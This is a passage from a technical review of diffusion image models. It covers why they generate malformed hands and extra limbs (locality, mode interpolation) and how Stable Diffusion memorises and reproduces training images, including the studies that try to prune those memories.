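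In *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026) found another limit after deriving the same kind of formula for models in which each pixel takes one of a few fixed values and noise replaces it with a random one. With eight values and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the formula and a trained network gave the same most likely value 92% of the time for 3 by 3 patches, but only 82% for 7 by 7. A patch w pixels wide with K possible values per pixel can take K^(w²) forms, so the training set covers a rapidly shrinking share of them as patches grow. The disagreement shrank with more training images. When good matches are scarce, a network must be doing something other than looking up patches.

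### Three-legged trousers

On FashionMNIST, Kamb and Ganguli's networks generated trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, the kind of errors familiar to users of image generators. The formula produced the same errors when given the same noise.

Because every step of the formula can be inspected, we can see why this happens. In roughly the last third of the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether a region becomes a trouser leg depends only on its immediate surroundings. At that scale, a third leg looks the same as a second one. As with the white blobs, each part can fit its surroundings regardless of how many parts there are in total.

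Locality restricts only a single step, however. A pixel affects its neighbours in one step and their neighbours in the next, so distant pixels can coordinate to some extent. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, studied this spread in small convolutional models trained on artificial data and on MNIST. The statistical dependence between two points grew as a simple model of Brownian motion predicts. Brownian motion takes four times as long to cover twice the distance, which suggests that distant parts of a figure coordinate slowly.

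Locality is a much less certain explanation for extra fingers in commercial systems than for the errors in trousers, because the attention layers in commercial systems can connect any two parts of the picture. If locality does explain the extra fingers, these systems must have learned to generate each part of the picture from what is near it.

### Does locality come from the network or the photographs?

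There is good evidence that networks do learn it. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2025), Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues found a similar local bias across various pretrained networks. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes how models with different architectures, trained on the same data and started from the same noise, often produce nearly identical pictures. If locality came mainly from the network's design, we would expect those pictures to differ more.

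Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that diffusion models rely on nearby pixels because of patterns in the training photographs. They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly each input pixel affected the output at the centre. The pattern of influence was similar in both models, although nothing in the transformer's attention favours nearby patches.

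Their explanation starts from the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours. When noise hides a pixel's true colour, its neighbours are the best evidence for it. With a lot of noise, the denoiser has to average over a wide area, and with very little, the pixel itself is nearly enough. The best denoiser that is restricted to linear operations, known as the Wiener filter, makes this exact. It splits the image into principal components, which are the patterns in which the pixels of the training images vary together, and multiplies each component by

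λ² / (λ² + σ²)

where λ² is the variance of the training images along that component. At σ = 1, a component with variance 4 keeps 80% of its strength and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. At σ = 0.1, both keep more than 95%. As the noise disappears, everything passes through and each output pixel depends only on itself. The formula mentions only the data and the noise level, so it predicts the same shrinking neighbourhood for any network that behaves like this filter.

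Lukoianov and colleagues then tried to change the locality by changing the data. They added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every CIFAR-10 picture, so that all the pixels on the W varied together, and trained a new U-Net on these pictures. At low noise, the map of influential pixels took the shape of the W. The network had learned a non-local pattern from the data, even though it was made of convolutions. This also happens with unaltered data. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred portraits, the output near one eye depends on pixels around the other.

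They also replaced the fitted patches in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with regions calculated from the training images, and tested several formulas against a trained U-Net.

| Source of the prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
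| Same network, trained again | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

(These are average r² values over 128 pictures. A negative value means that the prediction is worse than a constant.)

The patch formula scores 0.30 here on CIFAR-10, whereas Kamb and Ganguli reported 0.90 for their U-Net. They deliberately left out normalisation layers, which can carry information across the whole picture, while Lukoianov and colleagues used a standard U-Net with only its attention removed. Sampling and training also differed, so it is hard to know how much each difference matters. But the patch formula's near-perfect scores probably apply only to networks built to be strictly local. The new formula scores higher on this test but still well below a second training run, particularly on MNIST. It uses only pairwise correlations between pixels and assumes that the same pixels matter in every picture.

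The two explanations are largely compatible. The W experiment shows that data can override the tendency of convolutions if the network's field of view is wide enough. A ResNet with a field of view 17 pixels across can't link features 25 pixels apart, whatever its training data. The architecture therefore limits how far apart linked features can be, and the data determine what the network does within that limit. In the revised version of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture influences image quality, but say its main role is to capture the locality already in the data.

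For malformed limbs, the source of the locality matters less than its presence, because distant parts develop separately either way. But the data-based account suggests why hands might be harder than faces. In centred portraits the eyes are in the same two places, so a simple correlation connects them. Fingers appear at many positions and angles, so no fixed pair of pixels connects one finger with another. Lukoianov and colleagues did not study hands, so this is only a plausible extension of their argument.

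### Images between the clusters

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier, different explanation of impossible images in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They define a "hallucination" as a sample that has practically no chance of occurring in the true distribution. They argue that such samples arise when the data form separate clusters, or modes, and the model fills in the space between them.

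The cause is the abrupt change in the ideal denoiser's output between two training points. A network learns a more gradual change, and some samples end up in between. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples. A small share fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. No samples fell there when they used the exact score instead of the network's. The share fell with more training data, more steps and greater distance between the clusters. In a grid of 25 clusters, samples outside the clusters appeared only between nearest neighbours.

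Later work supports this part of the theory. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with three similar clusters, a stronger penalty on the network's weights made the learned score smoother and produced more impossible samples. But smoothing also produces useful new samples. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, showed that when the training points lie along a line, a smoothed score generates new points between them on the line, which is desirable if the true data fill it. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) also points out that not every interpolation is a hallucination.

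The theory is harder to test on images. Aithal and colleagues made training images with three columns, one for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon. Each shape appeared with a probability of one half. No training image had two shapes of the same kind, but about 5% of the generated ones did. Because an image with two squares is not a pixel-by-pixel blend of two training images, they looked at the U-Net's internal activations. In a two-dimensional map of these activations, the images with two squares lay between a group with a square at the top and a group with a square at the bottom. They conclude that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. Such maps can distort distances, however, and Aithal and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations removed the extra square. The patch theory would also predict extra squares, for the same reason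 it predicts extra trouser legs.

They then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a plain white background. It still generated hands with missing fingers and hands with six to eight. This result is important whatever one thinks of the theory, because it rules out a popular explanation as a complete one. People often blame malformed hands on web photographs in which the hands are small or partly hidden, and these were clear pictures of whole hands. (Poor photographs could still make the problem worse in large systems.)

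However, the hands are weak evidence for interpolation. Every training hand has five fingers, so a six-fingered hand doesn't fall between two clusters of finger counts. The clusters might be poses, and the model might add a sixth finger when it blends two positions of the same finger, but Aithal and colleagues did not identify the clusters. Their main evidence is indirect. In the simple datasets, the model's estimate of the finished picture kept changing late in sampling when the result was impossible. A filter based on these changes removed 80% of the malformed hands and kept 81% of the good ones. This shows that the model's estimates are unstable for malformed hands, which interpolation would explain, but other causes might too.

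### Testing the explanation on hands

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, tested whether the errors occur because the sampler's steps are too coarse. They built three training sets with strict rules about number: simple shapes, computer-rendered mugs, apples and clocks, and 5,050 photographs of hands with exactly five fingers. Increasing the sampling steps from 25 to 100 reduced counting errors on the two artificial sets but often failed to help with hands. So the benefit Aithal and colleagues saw from extra steps with clusters of numbers does not carry over reliably, and the errors with hands probably come mostly from what the network has learned.

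Dynamic guidance, a repair method designed around interpolation, provides a second test. It pushes each picture towards its most probable class during sampling, so that the picture does not end up between two classes. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, compared it with other methods on several datasets. Dynamic guidance cut the share of impossible samples from 20.2% to 11.1% on a grid of 25 clusters, and from 37.3% to 23.6% on handwritten digits. It did not help on hands, where the share was 29.3% before and 29.7% after. A classifier can separate digits into classes, but a good hand and a six-fingered one may well be in the same class. The result on hands is therefore evidence against interpolation between classes, though interpolation between unlabelled clusters could still be the cause.

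Sobieski and colleagues propose a complementary explanation, that the model treats the number of fingers as something that can vary, like skin tone or the angle of the wrist. When they made small changes to the starting noise, malformed hands changed more in the finished picture than correct ones did. They also estimated each picture's local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the picture can vary and still be something the model would generate. Malformed hands had a higher dimension, and this separated them from correct hands better than Aithal and colleagues' filter did.

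They tested the idea by lowering the dimension of any picture where it was unusually high, during a short stretch near the end of sampling. The share of malformed hands fell from 29.3% to 9.0%, as judged by people who did not know which method had produced each picture. Errors in simple shapes fell from 25.8% to 9.4%.

This is the best evidence so far that the extra dimensions are related to the cause, but it does not decide between the explanations. Sobieski and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, their correction pushes pictures towards peaks of probability, which would also remove samples that fall between clusters. The patch theory predicts an unnecessary degree of freedom too, since nothing in a patch mosaic fixes the number of limbs. A more decisive experiment would vary how far across the picture a network can draw information from, while keeping its score equally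 smooth, and measure how often extra fingers appear.

### How common are malformed hands in 2026?

The rates above come from small models trained only on hands. Aithal and colleagues labelled 40 of 128 generated hands (31%) as malformed. Sobieski and colleagues found a similar rate, 29.3%, with a different model. They also found lower rates for faces (8.2%) and animal faces (6.9%). This fits the idea that centred faces are easier, but those models also worked at a lower resolution, which makes faults harder to see.

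These studies give an error rate for only one full text-to-image system, Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model. Annotators judged 77.1% of its images malformed, and the correction reduced this to 53.1%. But Sobieski and colleagues used 64 images and had searched for a prompt that produced clear errors, so the 77.1% figure doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get a bad hand. They also had to adjust the correction for different pictures, because a high dimension may mean an extra finger or just an elaborate background.

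No comparable figure exists for the leading systems of 2026. Sobieski and colleagues say that the field lacks suitable benchmarks for large models, and the usual quality scores are a poor substitute. Fu and colleagues found that these scores, including FID, correlate only weakly with wrong finger counts. In Sobieski and colleagues' experiment, FID got slightly worse, from 16.3 to 16.6, while more than two thirds of the malformed hands disappeared. Developers such as the Qwen team now train their models directly to avoid implausible anatomy. This should make malformed hands rarer, but a lower rate would not show which explanation was right.

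## When does a prompt bring back a training image?

If a network learns to copy a repeated image sooner than a unique one, a model trained on pictures from the web should reproduce a few of its most repeated images and almost none of the rest. Outsiders could check this with Stable Diffusion because its training images and captions were public. Most later research on copying relies on three studies from 2022 and 2023.

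### How researchers found the copies

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues generated an image from each of 9,000 random captions in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4, then searched for the most similar training image. About 170 (1.88%) had an SSCD similarity score above 0.5, and many of these contained clearly copied material. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only 12 million training images, less than 0.6% of the total.

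None of the 9,000 generated images matched the training image whose caption was used as the prompt. The model usually reused part of another training image. In one case it reproduced a whole room and changed only the painting on the wall. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for nearly pixel-perfect copies of whole training images. They generated 500 images from each of the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, or 175 million images in all. A prompt ordinarily gives a different picture for each sample of starting noise, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the model was probably copying. The team compared those pictures with the training images and found 94 copies by a strict limit on the average pixel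 difference, and 109 when they included near-copies identified by eye. More than half showed a recognisable person. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", for example, returned a portrait of her that appears in the training data with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz".

That is about three copies per 10,000 captions, even though these captions were the most likely to produce one. Somepalli and colleagues report a figure 60 times higher because they also counted copied sofas and backgrounds. The rate of copying therefore depends heavily on what researchers count as a copy and how they choose the prompts.

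Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a test that needs much less computation. If a prompt leads to a copy, a single denoising step often produces a recognisable training image, whereas other prompts give only a blur after one step. Webster measured how much the denoiser changed pure noise in one step when given each caption from the two million most duplicated images, then examined the captions that produced the largest changes.

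### Whole images and templates

Webster sorted the copies into three types. An exact copy reproduces the training image whose caption was used as the prompt. A retrieved copy reproduces a different training image. A template copy reproduces most of a training image but varies one region. Online shops are a common source of templates, since they often show the same furnished room with carpets in many colours. To confirm a template copy, a researcher has to find the original and mask out the region that varies.

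| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact | Retrieved | Template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

The table lists the number of copies found, not rates. Webster tested DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney only with prompts from the 500 ranked most likely to produce copies in Stable Diffusion 1, and entered about 100 prompts into Midjourney by hand. The last two models in the table are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 that other developers had trained further. They still produced the copies, and Realistic Vision produced a larger number of exact copies than the original.

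None of the three types covers an image that copies one object from a training image, such as a sofa, into an otherwise new room. Webster also saw parts of training images appear in new positions, but the method could not count them.

Webster also released a list of 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1, which has become the standard test set. It labels 86 prompts as exact copies, 30 as retrieved, 229 as template and 155 as "none" (no copy found). These numbers differ from the counts in the table above. The labels are not fully reliable. In *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) found a prompt labelled "none" that produced pixel-level copies, and they rescored all the prompts.

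### Newer models

Much less is known about newer models. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) notes that few verified pairs of prompt and copied image exist for Stable Diffusion XL. To test a remedy on that model, the researchers first had to train it further on 51 of Webster's pairs so that it would copy the images. Their experiment can show whether the remedy works on a larger network, but not how often the original model copies. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, say that researchers have not yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, another open model, for memorisation.

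Kim and No used Stable Diffusion 1.4, as most studies of the mechanism do, because it has public training data, hundreds of known copies of training images, and published results to compare new methods against. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial systems. The drawback is that nearly everything known about the mechanism comes from a 2022 U-Net with a CLIP text encoder.

### Repeated images

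Nasr and colleagues found that most of the images they recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Even 100 copies make up only about one in a million training examples. Because they searched only among highly duplicated images, their figure overstates how much repetition copying requires. Somepalli and colleagues started from random captions and also found that the training images that closely matched a generated one had more duplicates, with an average of 34.1 compared with 11.6 for a random training image.

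*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, compares models trained with and without near-duplicate images in the data. The comparison counts suspected copies of training images by looking for groups of nearly identical outputs. Removing the near-duplicates cut the number of suspected copies to a fifth.

Somepalli and colleagues point out that repetition matters only if some images are repeated more than others. With the same number of training steps, a dataset that contains every image 1,000 times should give the same model as one that contains every image once. The effect depends on each image's share of the training examples, which agrees with the theory that the time needed to copy an image is inversely proportional to that share.

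Repetition alone is not enough, however, since the great majority of the 350,000 most duplicated images did not come back. Webster found that images that the model reproduced exactly were more likely than other highly duplicated images to have the same caption each time. This is probably because a repeated caption lets the network learn one strong link to the image, whereas a hundred different captions spread the same training over a hundred weaker links.

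A model can also reproduce an image that appears only once in its training data. Nasr and colleagues tested Imagen, a Google model with two billion parameters, on the 500 training images that differed most from the rest. It reproduced three, none of which had duplicates in the data. When they ran the same test on Stable Diffusion with 10,000 unusual images, they found no copies. They attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller dataset, all of which should make copying easier.

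Template copies are an intermediate case. Each training image shows a different carpet, so the complete images are not highly duplicated, but the rest of the room may recur hundreds of times. A program that looks for near-identical pictures can therefore miss them. Webster suggests that this is why models still produced template copies after their developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

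### Captions that pick out one image

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, found that text influences copying about as much as duplicated images do. Copying was common in their models with captions, while models without text input often did not copy. They therefore proposed varying the captions at random during training.

In theory, an ideal denoiser given a caption that belongs to only one training image outputs that image. An uninformative caption can bring back its image as well as a detailed one can. Two of the prompts that reliably produce copies are "Mothers influence on her young hippo" and a headline about which part Ian McShane might play in *Game of Thrones*, and neither describes the picture in much detail. Researchers often call such captions "specific", but these two are specific only in the sense that they belong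 to one image. Kim and No cite Gu and colleagues, who identify uninformative captions and labels as a critical cause of memorisation.

### Signs inside the network

A prompt that leads to a copy has an unusually large effect on the denoiser. Wen and colleagues (2024) measured this effect as the size of the difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt:

‖ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)‖

Guidance multiplies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. According to Kim and colleagues, this difference identifies copies with almost perfect accuracy. Most prompts fit many different pictures, so the first estimate isn't specific to any of them and the prompt changes it little. A memorised prompt points to one picture from the start, which is also why Webster's single-step test works.

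Ren and colleagues (2024) found that when a model copies a training image, its cross-attention concentrates on a few "trigger" tokens, especially the marker that ends the prompt and the padding after it. They reduced copying by blocking attention to these tokens.

The pattern is less consistent than that remedy requires. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, found that attention peaked strongly at the end marker for exact copies, but several other tokens often had even larger peaks. For template copies, the end marker received no more attention than in ordinary images, and in the early steps it received less. Ren and colleagues' remedy worked poorly on template copies.

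Zhao and colleagues conclude that exact copies and template copies have different attention patterns. But when they tracked attention to the end marker across the denoising steps, they took the exact copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the template copies from version 2.0. The two versions have different text encoders, which also pad prompts differently, so the encoder could explain some or all of the difference in attention.

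### Which part of the prompt carries the picture?

To test whether a copy depends on the end marker, Kim and No changed the embeddings that the image network receives. Attention maps alone can't show this dependence.

Version 1.4 always passes 77 embeddings to its image network, and these are of four kinds:

- one for a marker that starts the prompt
- one for each word or word piece
- one for the marker that ends the prompt
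- padding, which fills the remaining positions

CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so the embedding at each position can only contain information from that position and earlier ones. The end marker comes after all the words, so its embedding can summarise them. CLIP's training compares only this embedding directly with pictures, so it is the only one explicitly trained to represent the whole sentence.

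Version 1.4 pads prompts with extra end markers. Like the real end marker, these come after all the words, and their embeddings are almost identical to its embedding. Every prompt known to reproduce a training image has fewer than 40 tokens, so the image network receives almost the same summary of the prompt more than 30 times.

To get prompts that reliably reproduced training images, Kim and No combined Webster's 86 exact-copy prompts with 372 from a larger collection. Each of the 372 had to reproduce one training image with ten different samples of starting noise. For each of the 458 prompts, they replaced some embeddings with zeros or with other embeddings, then compared the new image with the one generated from the unaltered embeddings.

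| Embeddings after the start marker | Average SSCD similarity to the unaltered output |
| --- | --- |
| End marker set to zero | 0.95 |
| Padding replaced with the end marker's embedding | 0.85 |
| Words and end marker replaced with the average padding embedding | 0.50 |
| Words and padding replaced with the end marker's embedding | 0.49 |
| Words set to zero | 0.42 |
| Padding set to zero | 0.07 |
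| End marker and padding set to zero | 0.04 |

Removing the real end marker made almost no difference, because the padding contains the same information. Removing the padding produced an unrelated picture, even though the words and the end marker were still there. Kim and No conclude that copying depends mainly on the padding and that the word embeddings have "surprisingly minimal influence".

The second half of that conclusion is too strong. The study's threshold for memorisation is a similarity above 0.5, and the average without the word embeddings was 0.42. The pictures kept much of their structure but changed considerably. The finding also concerns the word embeddings, not the words themselves. Changing a word in the prompt also changes the embeddings of the end marker and all the padding, so a single word can still trigger a copy.

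The comparison between padding and the end marker is also uneven. In a prompt of typical length, setting the padding to zero removes 55 to 60 embeddings, while setting the end marker to zero removes one. Removing all the padding also often ruined the image, so we can't tell from this result whether padding matters specifically for copying or for image generation in general. Another of their experiments suggests the latter. Swapping the end markers of two prompts changed nothing visible, but swapping the padding as well made the image match the other prompt.

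A gentler intervention gives better evidence. Kim and No replaced the end markers used as padding with exclamation marks, which have a different and more neutral embedding. Average similarity fell to 0.14, and to 0.08 when they also set the real end marker to zero. The images still fitted their prompts about as well as before, and different starting noise again led to clearly different pictures. Images from 1,500 ordinary prompts were of nearly the same quality. Two older remedies, which insert random words or numbers into the prompt, left average similarity at 0.58 and 0.53. Because changing the padding stopped the copying and left most other abilities intact, it is good evidence that version 1.4 retrieves these images largely through the repeated end markers.

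It worked less well on Webster's full list of 500 prompts, where average similarity was 0.39. Kim and No excluded most of this list from their main experiments because many of the prompts copy unreliably or produce poor images. But the list also contains 229 template copies, for which padding may matter less, and they did not report separate results for these.

### Did the padding or the data change copying in version 2.1?

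Kim and No support their explanation by comparing version 1.4 with version 2.1, which produces almost no exact copies. Version 2.1 uses a different text encoder, OpenCLIP, which pads prompts with exclamation marks. Kim and No argue that this change, rather than the removal of duplicates from the training data, is the main reason for the improvement.

The comparison can't support that claim because both the padding and the training data changed. Webster reports that the developers of version 2.0 removed duplicates before training, and version 2.1 is a further-trained form of 2.0. Kim and No ran no experiment to separate the effects of the two changes.

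Other evidence points to the data. The experiments for Stable Diffusion 3 show that removing duplicates can cut copying substantially on its own. Webster's released labels list 86 exact copies for version 1 but only four for version 2, while template copies fell only from 229 to 215. We would expect this pattern if the developers had removed repeated images but missed repeated templates. The padding explanation can account for it only if repeated end markers matter much more for exact copies than for template copies. That is possible, given the weaker result on the full list, but Kim and No don't explain why.

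Copying also occurs without these end markers. Imagen uses T5 as its text encoder, and it reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images that Nasr and colleagues tried. They also recovered 1,280 training images from small CIFAR-10 models that had no text input.

The experiments on version 1.4 still show how a finished model retrieves a memorised image, but they don't show why it memorised the image. A network trained with repeated end markers will learn to take information from them, but it might have learned to take the same information from somewhere else if the padding had been neutral. Training two models on the same data with different padding would show whether the padding causes memorisation, but Kim and No worked only with models that others had already trained.

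### What guidance does in the first steps

Kim and colleagues studied what happens after the prompt reaches the image network. They used 436 of Webster's prompts and generated 50 images from each, with and without guidance. Copying was stronger at the common guidance weight of 7.5 than at 1, where guidance has no effect.

They explain this by looking at the first denoising step, when the noisy grid x is almost pure noise. With an empty prompt, the noise estimate is therefore close to x itself. With a memorised prompt, the denoiser treats x as noise plus a faint trace of the training image y, so its noise estimate leaves that trace out:

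ε(x, ∅) ≈ x

ε(x, c) ≈ x − (α/σ) · y

As before, α and σ set the amounts of image and noise. With a guidance weight of ω, the resulting estimate of the clean image is

(x − σ · guided estimate) / α ≈ ω · y

At ω = 1, this is the training image. At ω = 7.5, it is the training image at 7.5 times its proper strength. (A revised version of the paper gives the more accurate result μ + ω · (y − μ), where μ is the average of the training images, because the average is the best estimate without a prompt.)

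The sampler uses this exaggerated estimate to make the next noisy grid, which then contains too much of the training image and too little of the original noise. Runs that began with different noise quickly become alike. The less the grids differed after ten of the 50 steps, the more strongly the finished images showed copying, with a correlation of 0.71. Kim and colleagues also measured the excess of the training image in the grids over the whole process, which had a correlation of 0.92 with copying. This second figure is less impressive than it looks because it includes the last steps, when the grid is nearly the finished picture, so a picture that resembles the training image will almost inevitably score highly on both measures.

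Kim and colleagues describe an intervention by Jain and colleagues (2025), who switched guidance off during the early steps and turned it on later. This prevented copies, which is stronger evidence that early amplification helps to cause them.

Kim and colleagues also argue that overfitting alone can't explain memorisation, because with guidance the error in the first step is larger for copied images than for others. But training never uses guidance, so the error with guidance doesn't measure how closely the network fits its training data. Without guidance, they found a smaller error for copied images at every stage they examined, as overfitting predicts. Guidance amplifies a link between a caption and an image that the network has already learned.

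The accounts of Kim and No and of Kim and colleagues are compatible for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The padding could supply most of the signal that identifies the training image, and guidance would then amplify it. The two accounts differ on how general the cause is. Kim and colleagues found the same early amplification in version 2.1, which uses neutral padding instead of repeated end markers, so the amplification does not require those markers. They have not yet extended the analysis to flow-matching models, the type most current systems use.

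## Where in the network is a memorised image stored?

The padding and the guidance help reproduce a memorised image, but neither can store it. Stable Diffusion's developers used a pretrained CLIP and kept its weights fixed, so the details of a memorised photograph must be in the weights of the image network. If only a few weights held those details, a developer could delete one photograph from a finished model without retraining it. Two 2024 studies reported that this was possible.

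### Switching off a few weights

*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) examined the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that compute the value vectors for cross-attention, treating each entry of a value vector as a neuron. Its method, NeMo, records how active each neuron usually is on ordinary prompts. For a prompt that produces a copy, it switches off the neurons whose activity is furthest from normal, then switches off more until the first denoising step varies normally with the starting noise. It then switches the neurons back on one at a time, and leaves off only those whose return brings back the copying.

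Preventing an exact copy took a median of four switched-off neurons, and for 28 prompts a single neuron was enough. The median similarity to the training image fell from 0.83 to 0.09, while the pictures fitted their prompts about as well as before. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left the similarity at 0.80. Template copies involved more neurons, with a median of 21, and about a third involved 50 or more.

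Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, studied a different part of the network, the feed-forward layers that follow attention. They adapted Wanda, a method for removing unimportant weights from language models, to find important ones instead. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the input it receives. They set a weight to zero if its score for memorised prompts was in the top 1% of its row and higher than its score for an empty prompt.

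Chavhan and colleagues found largely the same weights with ten different sets of ten prompts, and removing the weights found with one set reduced copying on the remaining prompts in Webster's list of 500. They concluded that memorised images share one small region of the network. They also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on a collection in which 100 images occurred 50 times each. A search for copies found eight of the 100 images before pruning and none afterwards.

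Neither experiment shows that the pruned weights contain the pictures. A neuron in a value layer has 768 incoming weights, one for each number in a token's embedding, whereas the latent of a full-size image has 16,384 numbers. Two of NeMo's neurons account for 17% of the exact-copy prompts, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. A single neuron can hardly hold several different portraits, but it can help trigger the copying of all of them. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe their neurons as triggers for copying that other parts of the network carry out. Chavhan and colleagues select weights by comparing memorised prompts with an empty one, so the overlap they found could also come from weights that respond strongly to any text.

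More recent work supports the idea that the trigger is concentrated. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports that a small set of heads contains 61% of the neurons NeMo identifies, and 77% in the earliest layers. It selects the heads separately for each prompt, as NeMo does with neurons, so the two studies agree on how a known prompt sets off a copy but don't show whether another input could do the same.

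### Bringing the copies back

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), several of whom had developed NeMo, tested this in *Finding Dori*. They pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each method and then searched for other text embeddings that would make it produce the supposedly deleted images. They counted an image as reproduced if at least one of ten samples had an SSCD score above 0.7.

| Model and images | Share reproduced, original prompts | Share reproduced, other embeddings |
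| --- | --- | --- |
| No pruning, memorised images | 0.98 | – |
| NeMo, memorised images | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Wanda pruning, memorised images | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| No pruning, images not memorised | 0.00 | 0.02 |

(The paper's main results give 0.00 for the last figure, but its text and appendix give 0.02.)

These embeddings need not correspond to any words, so the test measures what remains in the model, even if a user could not obtain it by typing a prompt. When Kowalczuk and colleagues used an existing method to search for a written prompt instead, they recovered none of the images.

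The control in the last row is essential because, with enough steps, such a search can make the model produce any picture. The embeddings for one prompt contain 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the latent they have to determine. In a search of 1,000 steps, the team reproduced all 100 ordinary photographs they tried. The evidence for memorisation is therefore the difference in how many steps the search takes. In the unpruned model, memorised images took about ten steps, pictures the model had generated from ordinary prompts about 200, and ordinary photographs about 500.

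The main test stopped at 50 steps, when the share of images reproduced was 0.99 for memorised images and 0.02 for non-memorised ones. The non-memorised share rose to 0.08 after 100 steps and 0.25 after 150, so 50 steps is not a sharp boundary. But the gap at 50 steps is far too large to be caused by the choice of cutoff.

Memorised images were easier to recover after pruning with NeMo than with Wanda. After NeMo, a single step brought back 73% of the images, so the neurons it pruned probably store almost nothing of the images themselves. After Wanda, 25 steps brought back only 49%, which suggests that the pruning had damaged something needed to reproduce them. When Wanda removed 10% of the weights instead of 1%, the share fell to 1%, but FID rose from 16.9 to 37.3, compared with 14.4 for the unpruned model. A model this badly damaged draws many things worse, so its failure to draw the memorised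 images doesn't show that the removed weights had stored them.

Repeating NeMo was no more successful. For five rounds, the team pruned the neurons NeMo found, searched for new embeddings and applied NeMo to those. The search still recovered 99% of the images. The same weakness appeared in Stable Diffusion 2.0, where 32 images met the team's criterion for memorisation. NeMo reduced the share reproduced to 6% and Wanda reduced it to zero, but other embeddings raised it to 100% after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

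### How strong is the evidence against a single location?

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local and support this with three further comparisons of the inputs, activations and weights involved in producing a copy.

They first studied the inputs, running 100 searches for embeddings that produce one memorised image, each from a random starting point. All 100 succeeded, and the embeddings they found were further apart than the starting points. A remedy that blocks one region of the embedding space will therefore fail. But this result is weak evidence about where the image is stored, because many different inputs could lead to the same weights.

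The team next compared the activations that these embeddings produced at the first denoising step, using the same starting noise each time. In the layers that NeMo and Wanda prune, the activations differed about as much as those for 100 prompts that return different memorised images. This is almost inevitable in NeMo's layers, because a value vector is a token's embedding multiplied by a fixed matrix, so different embeddings give different values regardless of which image is generated. Wanda's feed-forward layers are more informative because they also receive information from the image. There, the differences were slightly smaller for embeddings that return the same image, but still large.

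A wider comparison in the appendix complicates the conclusion. In layers that work directly on image features, the activations for different images were much further apart, increasingly so deeper in the network. Kowalczuk and colleagues consider this natural, since different images require different outputs. But it also suggests that the routes to a single image start to converge inside the network.

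Finally, they applied the pruning methods to each embedding and measured agreement between two embeddings as the number of weights selected for both, divided by the number selected for either. Wanda's agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. The higher figures are partly an artefact, because NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers and the team counted two empty selections as perfect agreement.

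An agreement of 0.5 or 0.6 is well above chance, since two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an agreement of only about 0.005. The stronger argument against locality is that the weights selected with prompts for different images agreed about as well as those selected with different embeddings for the same image. Most of the shared weights are therefore not specific to any one photograph. This matches the overlap that Chavhan and colleagues found, but it makes it less likely that removing those weights would delete only a single image.

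### Removing an image by retraining

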